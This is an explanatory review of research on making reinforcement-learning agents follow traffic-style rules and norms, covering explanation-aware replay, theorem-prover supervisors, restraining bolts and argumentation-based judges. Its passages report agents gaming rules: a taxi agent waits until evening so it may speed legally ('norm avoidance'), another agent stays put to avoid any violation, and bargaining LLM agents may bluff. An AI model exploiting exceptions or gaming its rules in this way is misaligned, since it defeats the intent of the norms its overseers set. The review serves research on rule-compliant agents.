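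Two studies of language models allow concealment, which the speedboat simulation leaves out. In *Understanding LLM-Based Bargaining of Driving Agents in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic* (2026) and *Sharing the Road* (2026), one agent bargains for autonomous vehicles and another for human-driven ones. In each round, each agent sets a private target for its share of the road and announces a public claim, which may differ from the target. Bargaining ends when the public claims total no more than the whole road. For example, claims of 0.6 and 0.5 lead to another round, while claims of 0.5 and 0.45 end the bargaining and leave 0.05 of the road unused. The agents can therefore bluff, but their shares depend on the bargaining rather than on a rule about who is entitled to what. Because there is no equivalent of the full-information winner, no agreement can be counted as a violation.

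## Training agents on dense rule sets

In *Explanation-Aware Experience Replay in Rule-Dense Environments*, Sovrano, Raymond and Prorok (2021) trained their agents instead of giving them fixed programs like the speedboats'. They used the cultures of Raymond and colleagues to decide when an agent receives a penalty. They built two driving environments, GridDrive and GraphDrive, in which the same algorithm can train under rule sets of three sizes. The agent observes the properties that the rules refer to but not the rules themselves, which it has to work out from the penalties.

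No other vehicle competes for the road in either environment. The rules determine how fast a given vehicle may drive on a given road, so no agent has to yield to another. They still resemble a give-way code in form, because they are conditional clauses about properties, with exceptions. A program that cannot learn many such clauses on an empty road is unlikely to learn them when other vehicles are moving too.

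### GridDrive

GridDrive is a grid of 15 × 15 cells. Each cell is a road with a base type, such as motorway, city or school road, and modifiers such as roadworks, an accident or the weather. The vehicle also has properties, such as whether it is an emergency, civilian or work vehicle. The environment draws the roads and the vehicle's properties at random for every episode, so memorising a map does not help the learner.

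At each step the learner chooses one of four directions and a speed of up to 12. It observes the vehicle's properties, the properties of the neighbouring cells, its own coordinates and a record of the cells it has visited. The reward for the step is:

- −1, and the episode ends, if the vehicle breaks the speed rule;
- 0 if it enters a cell it has already visited;
- s′, its speed as a fraction of the maximum, if it enters a new cell legally.

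Entering a new cell at speed 6 therefore earns 0.5, and entering it at speed 12 earns 1. The best policy visits as many new cells as possible, each at the highest speed the rules allow.

### GraphDrive

GraphDrive replaces the grid with a network of junctions joined by roads. The learner chooses a steering angle of up to 45 degrees to either side and an acceleration between −7 and 1 metres per second squared. It observes the vehicle's properties and motion, its distance from the road, and the properties of the nearest road and of the roads that meet at the next junction. The speed rules are the same as in GridDrive. Leaving the road, or making a U-turn away from a junction, also costs 1 point and ends the episode.

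GraphDrive has two reward schemes. In the dense scheme, the vehicle earns its normalised speed for every frame it spends driving legally on a new road. These rewards add up to roughly the distance driven. For example, the vehicle earns 10 points on a road whether it takes 20 frames at half speed or 10 frames at full speed. Driving faster increases the total reward mainly because it leaves time for more roads before the episode reaches its maximum length.

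In the sparse scheme, the vehicle earns nothing while driving and 1 point when it reaches a new junction. Early in training, it receives only zeros and penalties until it completes a whole road without a mistake, so staying still looks better than anything else it has tried.

### The three rule sets

Both environments come with the same three rule sets:

| Rule set | Road properties | Vehicle properties | Distinct explanations |
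|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Medium | 5 | 2 | 12 |
| Hard | 9 | 6 | 20 |

An explanation here is the reason for a reward, such as the vehicle exceeding the speed limit for its type of road. If every property were yes or no, the Easy set would distinguish 8 combinations, the Medium set 128 and the Hard set 32,768. The learner cannot encounter every Hard combination often, so it must learn which properties matter together.

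Sovrano and colleagues list kinds of property but print no individual clauses. An invented pair in the same form shows what the learner faces:

- The speed limit on a school road is 3.
- An emergency vehicle may drive at up to 9 on a school road.

A civilian car that enters a new school road at speed 8 loses a point and its episode ends, while an ambulance that does the same earns 0.67. At speed 3, each earns 0.25.

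An ambulance driver that has learned only the general limit never receives a penalty on a school road. It loses up to half a point per cell, but it can discover this only if it happens to try a higher speed. An exception that tightens a limit is easier to discover because a vehicle that ignores it receives a penalty.

### Why ordinary replay neglects exceptions

The researchers trained DQN in GridDrive, and SAC and TD3 in GraphDrive. All three are standard algorithms that use experience replay. They store each transition (the state, the action taken, the reward and the next state) in a memory called a buffer, then learn by repeatedly drawing small batches from it and correcting their predictions on them.

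Suppose that an exception, such as priority for ambulances, applies to 1 transition in 200. If the program draws batches of 32 transitions at random, about 85% of the batches will contain no example of the exception. Most corrections to the neural network then come from ordinary traffic. Until the network learns to separate the two cases, these corrections will keep moving its predictions for ambulances towards those for cars.

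Prioritised experience replay, the researchers' baseline, draws some transitions more often than others. It ranks them by temporal-difference error, the gap between what the program predicted and what its latest experience implies. For DQN the basic form is

δ = r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a),

where Q is the program's estimate of the total future reward from taking action a in state s, and the maximum is over the actions available in the next state s′. If the program expected 2 points from an action that instead cost 1 and ended the episode, the error is −3. The larger the error, ignoring its sign, the more often the program replays the transition.

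Replaying experiences with large errors more often helps an agent learn from surprising events but ignores what caused them. A hundred large errors may all come from the same common mistake, while an exception the agent has met twice contributes only two. Sovrano and colleagues therefore wanted the replay buffer to record which rule led to each reward.

### Grouping experience by rule

They call their method explanation-aware experience replay. It works as follows:

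1. The environment returns a label with each reward, naming the rule that explains it.
2. The program stores the transition in a group with others that have the same label. If several labels apply, it uses the one with the smallest group.
3. To build a batch, the program first chooses a group, favouring those whose transitions have the largest total error.
4. It then draws transitions from that group, again favouring large errors.

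The researchers tested three kinds of label. Rule labels give the reason for a reward, and a designer has to write a function that identifies that reason. Performance labels record only whether the agent is doing better or worse than its recent average, so they would work in any environment. Combined labels split each rule's group into a better and a worse half.

Sovrano and colleagues compare the process to Luke Skywalker taking flying lessons from Chewbacca, whose language he does not understand, and gradually associating each growl with a kind of situation. The comparison overstates what the agent receives, because Luke hears the growls, whereas the label only determines where the program stores a transition and is never given to the agent as an input. The agent gets more practice on certain cases but isn't told what they have in common. Because the agent doesn't need the labels as input,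 it can drive without them after training, and the designer can change the rules without redesigning what the agent observes.

### How large each group may grow

A group for a rare exception is useful only if it retains enough examples. Let N be the capacity of the buffer, |C| the number of groups and ξ (xi) a number of at least 1 that the designer chooses. The smallest and largest permitted group sizes are:

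S_min = N / (|C| × ξ)

S_max = S_min + (ξ − 1) × |C| × S_min

For example, a buffer of 12,000 transitions might have 20 groups, one for each explanation in the Hard rule set. With ξ = 1, the minimum and maximum group sizes are both 600, so every group gets an equal share. With ξ = 3, the minimum is 200 and the maximum is 8,200, the space left for one common group when the other nineteen hold 200 each. When the buffer is full, the program deletes the oldest transition among the groups that exceed the minimum.

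The effect on an exception can be large. Suppose that it explains 0.5% of transitions and that the average priority of its transitions is 0.4, against 0.1 for all others. For ξ = 3, suppose also that one common group fills the space above the minimum. The exception's share of what the program replays would be:

| Method | Examples of the exception in the buffer | Share of replay |
|---|---|---|
| Random replay | 60 | 0.5% |
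| Prioritised replay | 60 | 2.0% |
| Grouped replay, ξ = 3 | 200 | 6.3% |
| Grouped replay, ξ = 1 | 600 | 17.4% |

The drawback is that the examples are older. Collecting 600 transitions of a kind that makes up 0.5% of experience takes 120,000 steps, and the agent may have driven quite differently when the oldest were recorded.

Sovrano and colleagues argue that equal groups can push the agent to work on exceptions before it has mastered the common cases, and that a moderate ξ avoids this. Their tuning only partly supports the argument, because they settled on ξ = 3 for SAC but ξ = 1 for DQN and TD3. Anyone repeating the work should also check the code, because the documentation for *XARL*, the software library that accompanies the paper, gives a different size for the largest group, S_min + ξ × S_min. For ξ = 3 in the example above, that would be 800 instead of 8,200.

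Replaying exceptions more often also overrepresents them in training. To compensate, the program gives less weight to corrections from transitions it is more likely to draw. Full compensation would cancel the exceptions' extra influence on average. The settings listed for XARL compensate only partially, so exceptions still have more influence than their frequency alone would give them.

### Two tables and one set of claims

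*Explanation Aware Experience Replay in Rule Dense Environments* has at least two versions, a preprint and the one *IEEE Robotics and Automation Letters* accepted in November 2021, and their results differ. In both, the researchers trained every agent for up to 40 million steps, divided the training into 20 equal stretches, and reported the median reward per episode in each agent's best stretch. The table below compares prioritised replay with grouped replay using combined labels.

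| Algorithm and task | Preprint: prioritised | Preprint: grouped | Journal: prioritised | Journal: grouped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN, GridDrive Easy | 16.48 | 14.98 | 17.13 | 14.70 |
| DQN, GridDrive Medium | 7.76 | 12.19 | 7.99 | 11.62 |
| DQN, GridDrive Hard | 2.01 | 3.64 | 1.99 | 3.14 |
| SAC, GraphDrive Easy, dense | 82.18 | 131.50 | 65.90 | 141.11 |
| SAC, GraphDrive Medium, dense | 67.79 | 115.31 | 65.78 | 111.40 |
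| SAC, GraphDrive Hard, dense | 29.57 | 32.63 | 26.85 | 32.58 |
| SAC, GraphDrive Easy, sparse | 4.17 | 4.75 | 3.57 | 4.83 |
| SAC, GraphDrive Medium, sparse | 3.09 | 2.80 | 2.61 | 2.47 |
| SAC, GraphDrive Hard, sparse | −0.04 | −0.12 | 1.15 | −0.09 |
| TD3, GraphDrive Easy, dense | 81.36 | 96.66 | 75.48 | 103.72 |
| TD3, GraphDrive Medium, dense | 0.00 | 73.75 | 75.48 | 78.34 |
| TD3, GraphDrive Hard, dense | −0.01 | 24.38 | −0.01 | 14.54 |
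| TD3, GraphDrive Easy, sparse | 2.30 | 3.17 | 2.65 | 2.55 |
| TD3, GraphDrive Medium, sparse | −0.03 | 2.12 | 0.34 | 2.75 |
| TD3, GraphDrive Hard, sparse | −0.03 | −0.03 | −0.03 | −0.05 |

In both versions, the researchers state that combined labels improved on the baseline by 57% in GridDrive Medium and 81% in GridDrive Hard. Those figures match the medians in the preprint, but the medians in the journal version work out to gains of 45% and 58%.

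Other claims also fit the preprint's results but not the journal version's. The researchers state that the best grouped agent lost to the baseline by 0.4% in GridDrive Easy, which is close to the preprint's result for performance labels (16.40 against 16.48). In the journal table, the best grouped agent is 13% behind. They also state that SAC with prioritised replay failed to learn the hardest sparse task. Its median score was −0.04 in the preprint but 1.15, a modest success, in the journal version.

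The researchers probably repeated the experiments for the journal and replaced the table, but left several old sentences in place. They did revise part of the discussion, which now credits the method with making learning possible only for TD3 on the Hard rule set, while the preprint lists more cases. A footnote also seems to have moved. The remark that all agents failed fits the TD3 row, but the journal table attaches it to the hardest sparse task for SAC, where four of the five agents had positive medians.

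In the journal table, the TD3 baseline has the same median and quartiles, to two decimal places, in GraphDrive Easy and GraphDrive Medium with dense rewards. One of these entries is probably a copying error, so the Medium comparison for TD3 is best set aside.

### Gains and failures

The disagreement between the two tables shows roughly how much the results vary. The researchers do not report how many independent runs each median is based on, and the ranges they give describe variation within one stretch of training. Between the two tables, SAC with prioritised replay went from failing the hardest sparse task to learning it, while TD3 with performance labels fell from 64.21 to 0.00 in GraphDrive Easy with dense rewards. A difference that appears in only one table is therefore weak evidence.

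Combined labels raised the score in GridDrive Medium and Hard by roughly 50% to 80%. They also raised SAC's score under all three rule sets when rewards were dense. With dense rewards, TD3 learned to drive under the Hard rule set only when it used some form of grouped replay.

Combined labels lowered the score in GridDrive Easy by 9% in the preprint and 14% in the journal version. They did not help SAC with sparse rewards under the Medium or Hard rule set, and no version of TD3 learned the hardest sparse task.

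Sovrano and colleagues suggest that agents struggle with sparse rewards because, if more groups contain penalties than successes, sampling across groups makes an agent train more on failures than on successes, and it may stop trying. A vehicle that never leaves its starting junction earns 0 and breaks no rule. If it occasionally made a mistake, it would earn slightly less, which would match medians just below zero.

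These failures weaken one of the paper's broader claims, that designers can use explanations instead of adjusting the reward. With combined labels and the Hard rule set, SAC learned in both versions when the reward was dense and failed in both when it was sparse, so the labels did not make up for a reward that gave too little information about progress.

The researchers also expected their method to help more as the rules became more complex. In GridDrive it did, lowering performance under the Easy set and helping most under the Hard set. But for SAC with dense rewards, the gain fell from 60% under the Easy set to 10% under the Hard set in the preprint, and from 114% to 21% in the journal version. Perhaps twenty rules and the control of a moving car were too much for the small networks, even with well-chosen examples. The results cannot confirm this, but they rule out a simple link between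 the number of rules and the benefit of grouping.

It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from the rules. In GraphDrive with dense rewards, rule labels alone worked about as well as combined labels for SAC, and much better than performance labels. In GridDrive, rule labels alone were not meaningfully better than prioritised replay, and only the combined labels helped. The method of choosing groups also mattered. When the program picked groups with equal probability instead of by total error, the journal score in GridDrive Hard fell from 3.14 to 0.95, less than half the baseline. The researchers report no experiment with the same number of arbitrary groups, which would show whether the meaning of the labels matters.

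In the journal version, DQN's baseline score fell from 17.13 under the Easy rule set to 7.99 and then 1.99 under denser sets. This at most suggests that more rules make the task harder to learn, because they may also have lowered the legal speeds and with them the highest possible score. A hand-written driver that looks up every limit would show what that score is. Without one, comparing methods under the same rule set is much safer than comparing results across rule sets.

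Even the best GridDrive scores are low. A vehicle that visited every cell at speed 1 would earn nearly 19 points, more than any agent's median, provided that the rules allowed that speed everywhere and the episode lasted long enough. The scores also do not show which rules an agent had learned, because a violation ends the episode and the total depends on how far the vehicle got first. An agent could double its total by learning the common limits without learning that ambulances are treated differently from cars. The environment labels every reward with a rule, so the researchers could have checked for such gaps by counting violations separately for each exception.

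### Later work

These experiments used small networks and algorithms that were already standard in 2021, so their scores are weak evidence of what a larger model could learn now. The environments remain more useful than the results, because a designer can plug in a new rule set and rerun the same task.

Later research has taken up the replay method more than how many rules an agent can learn. *ERCI*, from the AAAI conference proceedings, extracts causal factors from an agent's experience and uses them to decide what to replay. This could spare designers from writing a labelling function for each rule set. It reports gains in sample efficiency (how much experience an agent needs) and in explanations that match human reasoning, but neither measure shows whether an agent has learned a rare exception.

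Raymond's doctoral thesis, *Explanations for Autonomous Agents*, is more relevant to right of way because it extends the idea to several learning agents, each with only a partial view of its surroundings. Agents that exchanged explanations behaved more robustly and effectively as a group. This result does not show that they would yield to the vehicle with priority. Testing that would require GridDrive's dense rules and a second learner on the same road, with violations counted separately for each rule and exception.

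## Checking actions against norms by logical proof

GridDrive and GraphDrive use a culture to decide when a vehicle has broken a rule. A theorem prover, which is a program that derives conclusions from facts and rules by fixed logical steps, can do the same job. In 2021, Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, in *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, connected a prover to an agent that had already learned its task. Their module, the normative supervisor, runs at every step:

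1. A translator turns the current state into facts, such as the position of each object.
2. The translator adds the norms, written as rules.
3. The prover, SPINdle, derives which actions those rules require or forbid.
4. The supervisor removes the forbidden actions, and the agent's policy picks the most valuable of the rest.

If no action is left, the supervisor scores each action by the number of norms it complies with minus the number it violates, and picks the action with the highest score. This score treats all norms as equally serious, so crossing on red would count no more than failing to signal.

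The researchers tested the supervisor on the arcade game Pac-Man, in which Pac-Man eats food pellets in a maze and the game ends if a wandering ghost catches him. After he eats a power pellet, the ghosts become "scared" for a while, and he can eat them for 200 points each. The researchers added a norm that forbids eating ghosts. Obeying it lowers the highest possible score in their maze from 2,170 to 1,370. A ghost's next move cannot be predicted, so the supervisor forbids any move that could end in eating a ghost.

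### Norms that direct and norms that define

A regulative norm obliges, forbids or permits something. A constitutive norm states that one thing counts as another, for example that turning right counts as proceeding. It can't be broken, and it connects the words of a rule to the actions an agent can choose. A vehicle may have commands for waiting, turning right and driving straight on, but none for "proceeding", so a ban on proceeding has no effect until a constitutive norm states which of those commands count as proceeding.

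Some regulative norms, which philosophers call contrary-to-duty obligations, apply only after an agent has violated another norm. Suppose a vehicle must wait at a red light, but if it does not wait, it must at least crawl to limit the harm.

Deontic logic deals with obligation, prohibition and permission. The supervisor uses a defeasible version with three types of rule. A strict rule has no exceptions. A defeasible rule holds unless something overrides it. A defeater can block a conclusion but not establish one, so it is suitable for writing a permission as an exception to a ban.

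### The red-light rule as a proof

Neufeld (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, gives the example of a traffic code that forbids vehicles to proceed at a red light but permits them to turn right if it is safe. Moving within 1 metre of another object counts as unsafe. A designer could write this code for the prover as follows:

| Rule | Type |
|---|---|
| If the light is red, the vehicle must not proceed. | Defeasible |
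| If it must not proceed, it must not drive straight on. | Defeasible |
| If it must not proceed, it must not turn right. | Defeasible |
| If the light is red and the turn is safe, it may turn right. | Defeater |
| A turn is safe. | Defeasible |
| A turn within 1 metre of another object is not safe. | Strict |

The prover accepts a ban if an applicable rule supports it and every opposing rule is either inapplicable or overridden by a stronger applicable rule.

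Suppose that the light is red and the nearest object is 3 metres from the vehicle's path. The proof runs like this:

1. The light is red and no rule opposes the ban on proceeding, so the vehicle must not proceed.
2. It therefore must not drive straight on, because no rule opposes that ban either.
3. The same reasoning supports a ban on turning right, but here the permission opposes it. Nothing is within 1 metre, so the turn is safe and the permission applies.
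4. The designer has not ranked the ban above the permission, so the prover cannot establish the ban on turning right.

The vehicle may turn right or wait. If a pedestrian stands half a metre from its path, the strict rule classifies the turn as unsafe and the permission no longer applies. The prover then proves that turning right is forbidden, so the vehicle has to wait.

The proof depends on rules that a human reader would take for granted. If the designer forgets to write that turning right counts as proceeding, the vehicle may turn right on red even with the pedestrian in the way. A missing priority can also go unnoticed. If one defeasible rule requires an action, another forbids it, and neither is stronger, the prover can establish neither the duty nor the ban, so there is no provable violation to penalise. In a culture, the corresponding gap makes the result depend on who asks first.

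### Filtering moves and penalising them

The original supervisor filters the agent's moves during play. In effect, it blocks forbidden moves whenever a permitted one exists, so a low violation count is weak evidence of what the agent has learned.

Neufeld's 2022 paper uses the same prover during training instead. After the agent chooses an action, the prover checks whether a ban on that action follows from the norms. If it does, the agent receives a penalty; otherwise it receives 0. The agent keeps two running estimates for every action, one of future task reward and one of future penalties. This is multi-objective reinforcement learning, in which each goal has its own reward signal.

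Neufeld compared the two uses on a 5 × 3 grid with one ghost. Each agent trained for 9,000 games and then played 1,000 test games. The highest score without eating the ghost was 599.

| Penalties in training | Filter in test games | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 68.5% | 441.71 | 0.851 |
| No | Yes | 46.6% | 25.22 | 0 |
| Yes | No | 82.0% | 433.74 | 0.142 |
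| Yes | Yes | 86.3% | 448.23 | 0.001 |

The filter alone prevented every violation but ruined the agent's play, because the agent had learned a strategy that included eating the ghost and the filter intervened only at the last moment. Neufeld compares this to a car whose route crosses private land that it is banned from entering. If the car receives the ban only at the boundary, it has to turn back, but with earlier notice it would have taken another route.

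Penalties let the agent take the norm into account when planning, but it still ate a ghost in about one game in seven. Adding the filter to the same agent removed nearly all of these violations, so a permitted move must usually have been available, but the agent had not learned to choose it in every situation. With both methods in place, Pac-Man ate only one ghost, which he accidentally ran into just as he ate the power pellet.

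Neufeld then gave Pac-Man explicit permission to eat the ghost. The agent trained with penalties now got exactly the same results as the agent trained without them, so its behaviour correctly reflected the exception in the written norms.

The same test revealed a different problem in a larger maze with one blue ghost and one orange ghost. The agent could no longer store a separate estimate for every situation, so it relied on a short list of features, which included the number of nearby ghosts but not their colour. When Neufeld permitted it to eat only blue ghosts, it kept avoiding both kinds and ate 0.018 blue ghosts per game. After Neufeld replaced the count of nearby ghosts with a separate count for each colour, it ate 0.813 blue and 0.020 orange ghosts per game. The prover had applied the exception correctly, but the agent had lacked the information to use it. A vehicle that cannot tell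 an ambulance from a van would fail in the same way, even if its traffic rules were precise.

### When the size of a penalty does not matter

Whether the size of the penalty matters depends on how the two goals are combined. At the junction, the vehicle gains 1.71 points by running the red light, so a penalty of 1 is too small to prevent this and a penalty of 2 is enough. Neufeld assumes a different way of combining the goals and proves that the size of the penalty is then irrelevant.

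Let V be the total discounted penalty an agent can expect under a given policy. If the designer changes the penalty for every violation from q to p, V is multiplied by p/q for every policy. Since p and q are both negative, p/q is positive, so the policies with the best V stay the best. The set of most compliant policies is therefore the same for a penalty of 0.01 as for a penalty of 1,000.

This check determines the agent's action only if the agent puts compliance first. Under a lexicographic ordering, the agent first keeps the actions with the smallest expected penalty, then compares task rewards only among those. At the junction, it would wait even if the penalty for running the light were only 0.01 points, because no gain in task reward can offset a higher expected penalty.

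The other common method adds the goals together:

total value = task value + w × penalty value,

where w is a weight. Halving the penalty now has the same effect as halving w, so the designer still has to find a weight that is large enough. Neufeld cites a proof that such a weight exists whenever a fully compliant policy does. In the small maze the two methods led to identical behaviour, which is why one row of the table can stand for both.

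The result also assumes the same penalty for every violation. If the penalty is 5 for running a red light and 1 for speeding, multiplying both by ten changes nothing, but changing their ratio can change which violation an agent commits when it must commit one.

Discounting causes a further distortion. With a discount factor of 0.9, two violations seven steps from now count as 2 × 0.9⁷ = 0.96, slightly less than one violation now. An agent that puts compliance first could therefore still choose to break the norm twice later instead of once now. In *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, a doctoral thesis that builds on Neufeld's method, Alcaraz (2026) recommends not discounting violations in tasks of limited length.

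In the larger maze, the lexicographic agent never left its starting position, where it could not eat a ghost. This is a legitimate solution under a strict ordering, because no other policy violates the norm less often.

### Restraining bolts

Running a prover at every training step is slow. In *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024) also point out that the earlier method leaves out norms with deadlines. They adapted the restraining bolt, a technique that De Giacomo and colleagues introduced for safety constraints and named after the device that keeps droids obedient in *Star Wars*.

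A restraining bolt is a set of conditions on the history of an episode, each with a reward. The program converts each condition into a small tracker that changes state as events occur. For the norm "eat a ghost before your score reaches 100", the tracker records whether Pac-Man has eaten a ghost yet. The agent observes the trackers' states as well as its own surroundings, so it can learn duties that depend on earlier events.

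The original bolts reward an agent for satisfying a condition, which works badly for conditional norms. A driver who never meets a red light always satisfies the red-light rule, so an agent rewarded for this at every step has a reason to make the episode as long as possible.

Neufeld and colleagues illustrate the problem with a merchant who collects resources and sells them at a market. Extracting a resource earns 50 points and selling it earns 100. A norm forbids taking wood from trees, and the merchant receives r points for every step that complies. The merchant starts in an area with bandits and has three main options:

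- obey the norm, and take only ore to the market;
- break the norm, and take both ore and wood;
- stay with the bandits and fail to escape 15 times, which costs 50 points at the end but adds five more steps of reward for compliance.

With a discount factor of 0.9, obeying the norm beats breaking it only if r is above 103.14. Going to market beats staying with the bandits only if r is below 59.99, so no value of r meets both conditions.

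The researchers therefore replaced rewards for compliance with penalties for violations. In the same example, a penalty above 103.14 for taking wood makes obedience better than theft. The penalty has no upper limit, because staying with the bandits now earns the agent nothing and loses it 50 points, so it has no reason to linger.

### Conflicting norms

Two norms conflict when an agent cannot comply with both. The prover resolves a conflict by using the priority between the norms. If the stronger norm requires an action that the weaker one forbids, the action counts as compliant and incurs no penalty. Neufeld considers this right for a parent who speeds to get a dying child to hospital. It is less satisfactory when the agent itself caused the conflict, because the agent then has no incentive to avoid such situations.

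The prover method also handles contrary-to-duty obligations poorly. In the example of the vehicle that must wait at a red light or, failing that, crawl, a strict rule in the prover allows the vehicle only one action at a time, so the duty to wait forbids both crawling and driving at full speed. The agent receives the same penalty for either, even though the duty to crawl is meant to make crawling the better choice.

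Restraining bolts avoid both problems by giving each norm its own tracker and penalty. An agent that breaks the weaker norm to satisfy the stronger one still receives the weaker norm's penalty, and a vehicle that fails to wait receives a smaller penalty if it crawls. The penalties are difficult to choose. A method published in 2025 calculates them from a strict ranking of the norms, but it needed up to 256 GB of memory for two norms in a small environment.

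*Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL* (Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler, 2026) illustrates a more basic flaw in strict rankings with a self-driving car. If the car's highest norm is to avoid collisions, it stays in the garage, because any trip carries some risk of a collision and staying there carries none. Neither its passenger's request nor any lower norm can change that. A lower norm affects the choice between two policies only when they tie exactly on every norm above it. Such ties are rare where events are partly random, so in practice the agent may follow only the top norm.

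One solution is to set an acceptable level of risk. Makarova and Abbas (2025), in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, look for the policy with the highest task reward among those that satisfy a logical condition, such as avoiding a pit with at least a given probability. If the condition allowed a collision on one trip in a million, the car could leave the garage. Their algorithm finds a policy that small changes cannot improve, but this is not always the best policy, and the algorithm does not yet handle conflicts between norms.

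Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler keep the ranking but weaken it. They score a policy as

score = (average reward / highest possible reward) + Σ bʷ⁽ⁱ⁾ × cᵢ,

where cᵢ is the share of possible violations of norm i that the agent avoids, w(i) is the norm's rank (higher for more important norms), and b is a number of at least 1 that the designer chooses. If b is 1, all the norms and the task count equally. As b grows, the score approaches a strict ranking.

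For example, a change in policy might lower compliance with the top norm from 97% to 96% and raise compliance with the lower one from 60% to 80%. With b = 10 and ranks of 2 and 1, the score loses 100 × 0.01 = 1 and gains 10 × 0.2 = 2, so it rises overall. With b = 100, it loses 100 and gains 20, so it falls.

The researchers used the score to choose penalties, not to train the agent directly. For each set of norms, they tried 100 combinations of penalties, trained five policies with each, and kept the combination that produced the highest score with b = 10.

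### Pac-Man under several norms

The researchers tested this method in a maze of 5 × 18 cells with two ghosts and a maximum score of 1,795. They trained neural networks with DQN, the algorithm that Sovrano and colleagues used in GridDrive, and with PPO, which adjusts a policy directly instead of estimating the value of each action. To avoid reporting a lucky result from the search, they trained 20 new policies per setting for the final results and ran each for 10,000 games. The table shows some of these results.

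| Norms | Algorithm | Forbidden ghosts eaten per game | Games that missed the 100-point deadline | Games won | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | DQN | (3.71 ghosts in all) | (65%) | 84% | 1,490 |
| Eat no ghosts | DQN | 0.009 | – | 93% | 869 |
| Eat no ghosts, except blue ones | DQN | 0.053 | – | 90% | 1,214 |
| Eat no ghosts, except blue ones | PPO | 0.024 | – | 88% | 963 |
| Eat a ghost before reaching 100 points | PPO | – | 5.6% | 83% | 1,441 |
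| Eat no ghosts, but eat one before 100 points | PPO | 1.03 | 3.6% | 82% | 909 |
| Eat no ghosts, but eat one before 100 points | DQN | 0.093 | 40.6% | 18% | 44 |
| The same conflict, plus a duty to stop for one turn after eating a ghost | PPO | 1.10 | 3.3% | 90% | 1,030 |

When the norms permitted eating blue ghosts, the PPO agent broke the ban on eating orange ones less than half as often as the DQN agent. But it also ate only 0.73 blue ghosts per game, while the DQN agent ate 1.90, about as many as an agent without norms. The PPO agent partly extended the ban to blue ghosts, probably because it had trouble distinguishing them from orange ones.

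The two norms conflict, so the agent must violate at least one. The researchers ranked the deadline higher, so the best an agent can do is eat exactly one ghost. PPO came close, eating more than one ghost in only 5.6% of games. DQN mostly obeyed the lower-ranked norm and violated the higher-ranked one, and it won fewer than a fifth of its games. The method therefore depends heavily on the learning algorithm, even with carefully chosen penalties.

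PPO also learned the contrary-to-duty obligation, though it failed to stop about 3 times for every 1,000 ghosts it ate. DQN never failed. A filter against forbidden moves could not teach an agent to satisfy such a duty after a violation.

Raising b, which made the ranking nearly strict, improved compliance with the deadline only slightly and made compliance with the lower norm much worse. This happened even though the experiment used the version that permits blue ghosts, in which the norms need not conflict.

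Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler report mostly better results than earlier methods. The claim is well supported for the plain ban on eating ghosts, where OFTEN-DEEPRL, a 2025 method that uses logic-based planning, averaged 0.06 violations per game. When eating blue ghosts was permitted, it averaged 0.03 violations and scored 1,139. DQN scored higher but broke the norm more often, while PPO scored lower but broke it less often, so neither was clearly better. The agents also learned single norms from images of the screen, but training failed for sets of norms that conflicted. The researchers think the penalty for missing the deadline came too late for the networks to connect it with the earlier decision not to eat a ghost.

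### The Pinocchio pipeline

Alcaraz's system, π-NoCCHIO, uses the views of several stakeholders to determine whether a norm applies. A component called the judge contains an "avatar" for each stakeholder, such as a taxi company or the police. Each avatar is a set of arguments and constitutive norms representing that stakeholder's views.

After each action, the judge converts the new state into facts and works out which arguments they support. It then combines the avatars' arguments into one argumentation framework for each norm. The norm is an argument that others can attack. If the norm survives these attacks and the agent has not complied with it, the judge returns −1. The agent learns separate estimates of reward and violations, and prioritizes avoiding violations over earning reward.

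Alcaraz tested the system on a taxi in a grid of 10 × 10 cells, with roads, pavements and walls. At each step the taxi chooses a direction and a speed. It has to collect a passenger and deliver them to a building for 100 points. One passenger stands by the road, and another is at a parking spot, where pickup costs 5 extra points. The environment has three regulative norms:

| Norm | What defeats it | What restores it |
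|---|---|---|
| Do not drive on the pavement. | Nothing | – |
| Do not speed. | The taxi is late, meaning that it is evening and a passenger is on board. | The taxi is in a city. |
| Do not stop on the road. | The vehicle is a taxi. | The taxi is out of service, or a parking spot is near. |

Alcaraz trained agents for 2 million steps and watched how they behaved in four variants:

- **Taxi-A** is the basic version. The agent reached 77 points without violations, against a maximum of 79. It lost two points because it could not observe exactly when morning, when taxis are out of service, would end.
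- **Taxi-B** gives 50 points for collecting a passenger and no longer charges for time spent without one. The agent reached the maximum of 140.5, again without violations.
- **Taxi-C** randomly keeps the speed limit in force, with a probability of 10%, even when its exception should apply. This imitates a human operator who overrides the judge. The agent learned to respect the altered limit.
- **Taxi-D** offers a short cut across the pavement. An agent with a strict ordering went the long way round. An agent with a tolerance of one violation took the short cut and earned more.

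In Taxi-B, the agent unexpectedly waited until evening to collect its passenger, because it would then count as late and could speed legally. This variant had no penalty for waiting. Alcaraz calls creating an exception in this way norm avoidance.

The Taxi-C test does not show whether an agent can notice an unannounced change, because the system is designed to include any override in what the agent observes. It shows only that an agent can respond to a change it has been told about. Alcaraz also judged compliance in this variant by looking at the agent's recorded behaviour and gives no separate violation count for the altered steps.

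The tolerance in Taxi-D lets the agent consider any action whose expected violations are within a fixed margin of the best available. Like a small value of b, it would let the car leave the garage. But the agent applies the margin at every step, so a tolerance of one does not limit it to one violation per trip.

### Writing the norms and extracting the facts

The main advantage of these systems is that people can inspect how they judge an action. SPINdle logs which rules applied and which were defeated. In the Pinocchio pipeline, the avatars aren't needed after training, so a company can disconnect them to keep its arguments private, and investigators can reconnect them after an accident to see which norms were in force. These records explain why an action was a violation, but not why the agent chose it, because that choice still depends on estimates learned by trial and error.

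A filter also lets the designer change a norm without retraining the agent. With penalties, the designer would have to retrain it, because the agent has learned to avoid whatever was forbidden during training. Alcaraz's overrides avoid some of this retraining by letting an operator switch existing norms on or off, but the operator can't add new ones. An intruder could also use the overrides to switch off a norm, so Alcaraz suggests excluding the most sensitive norms.

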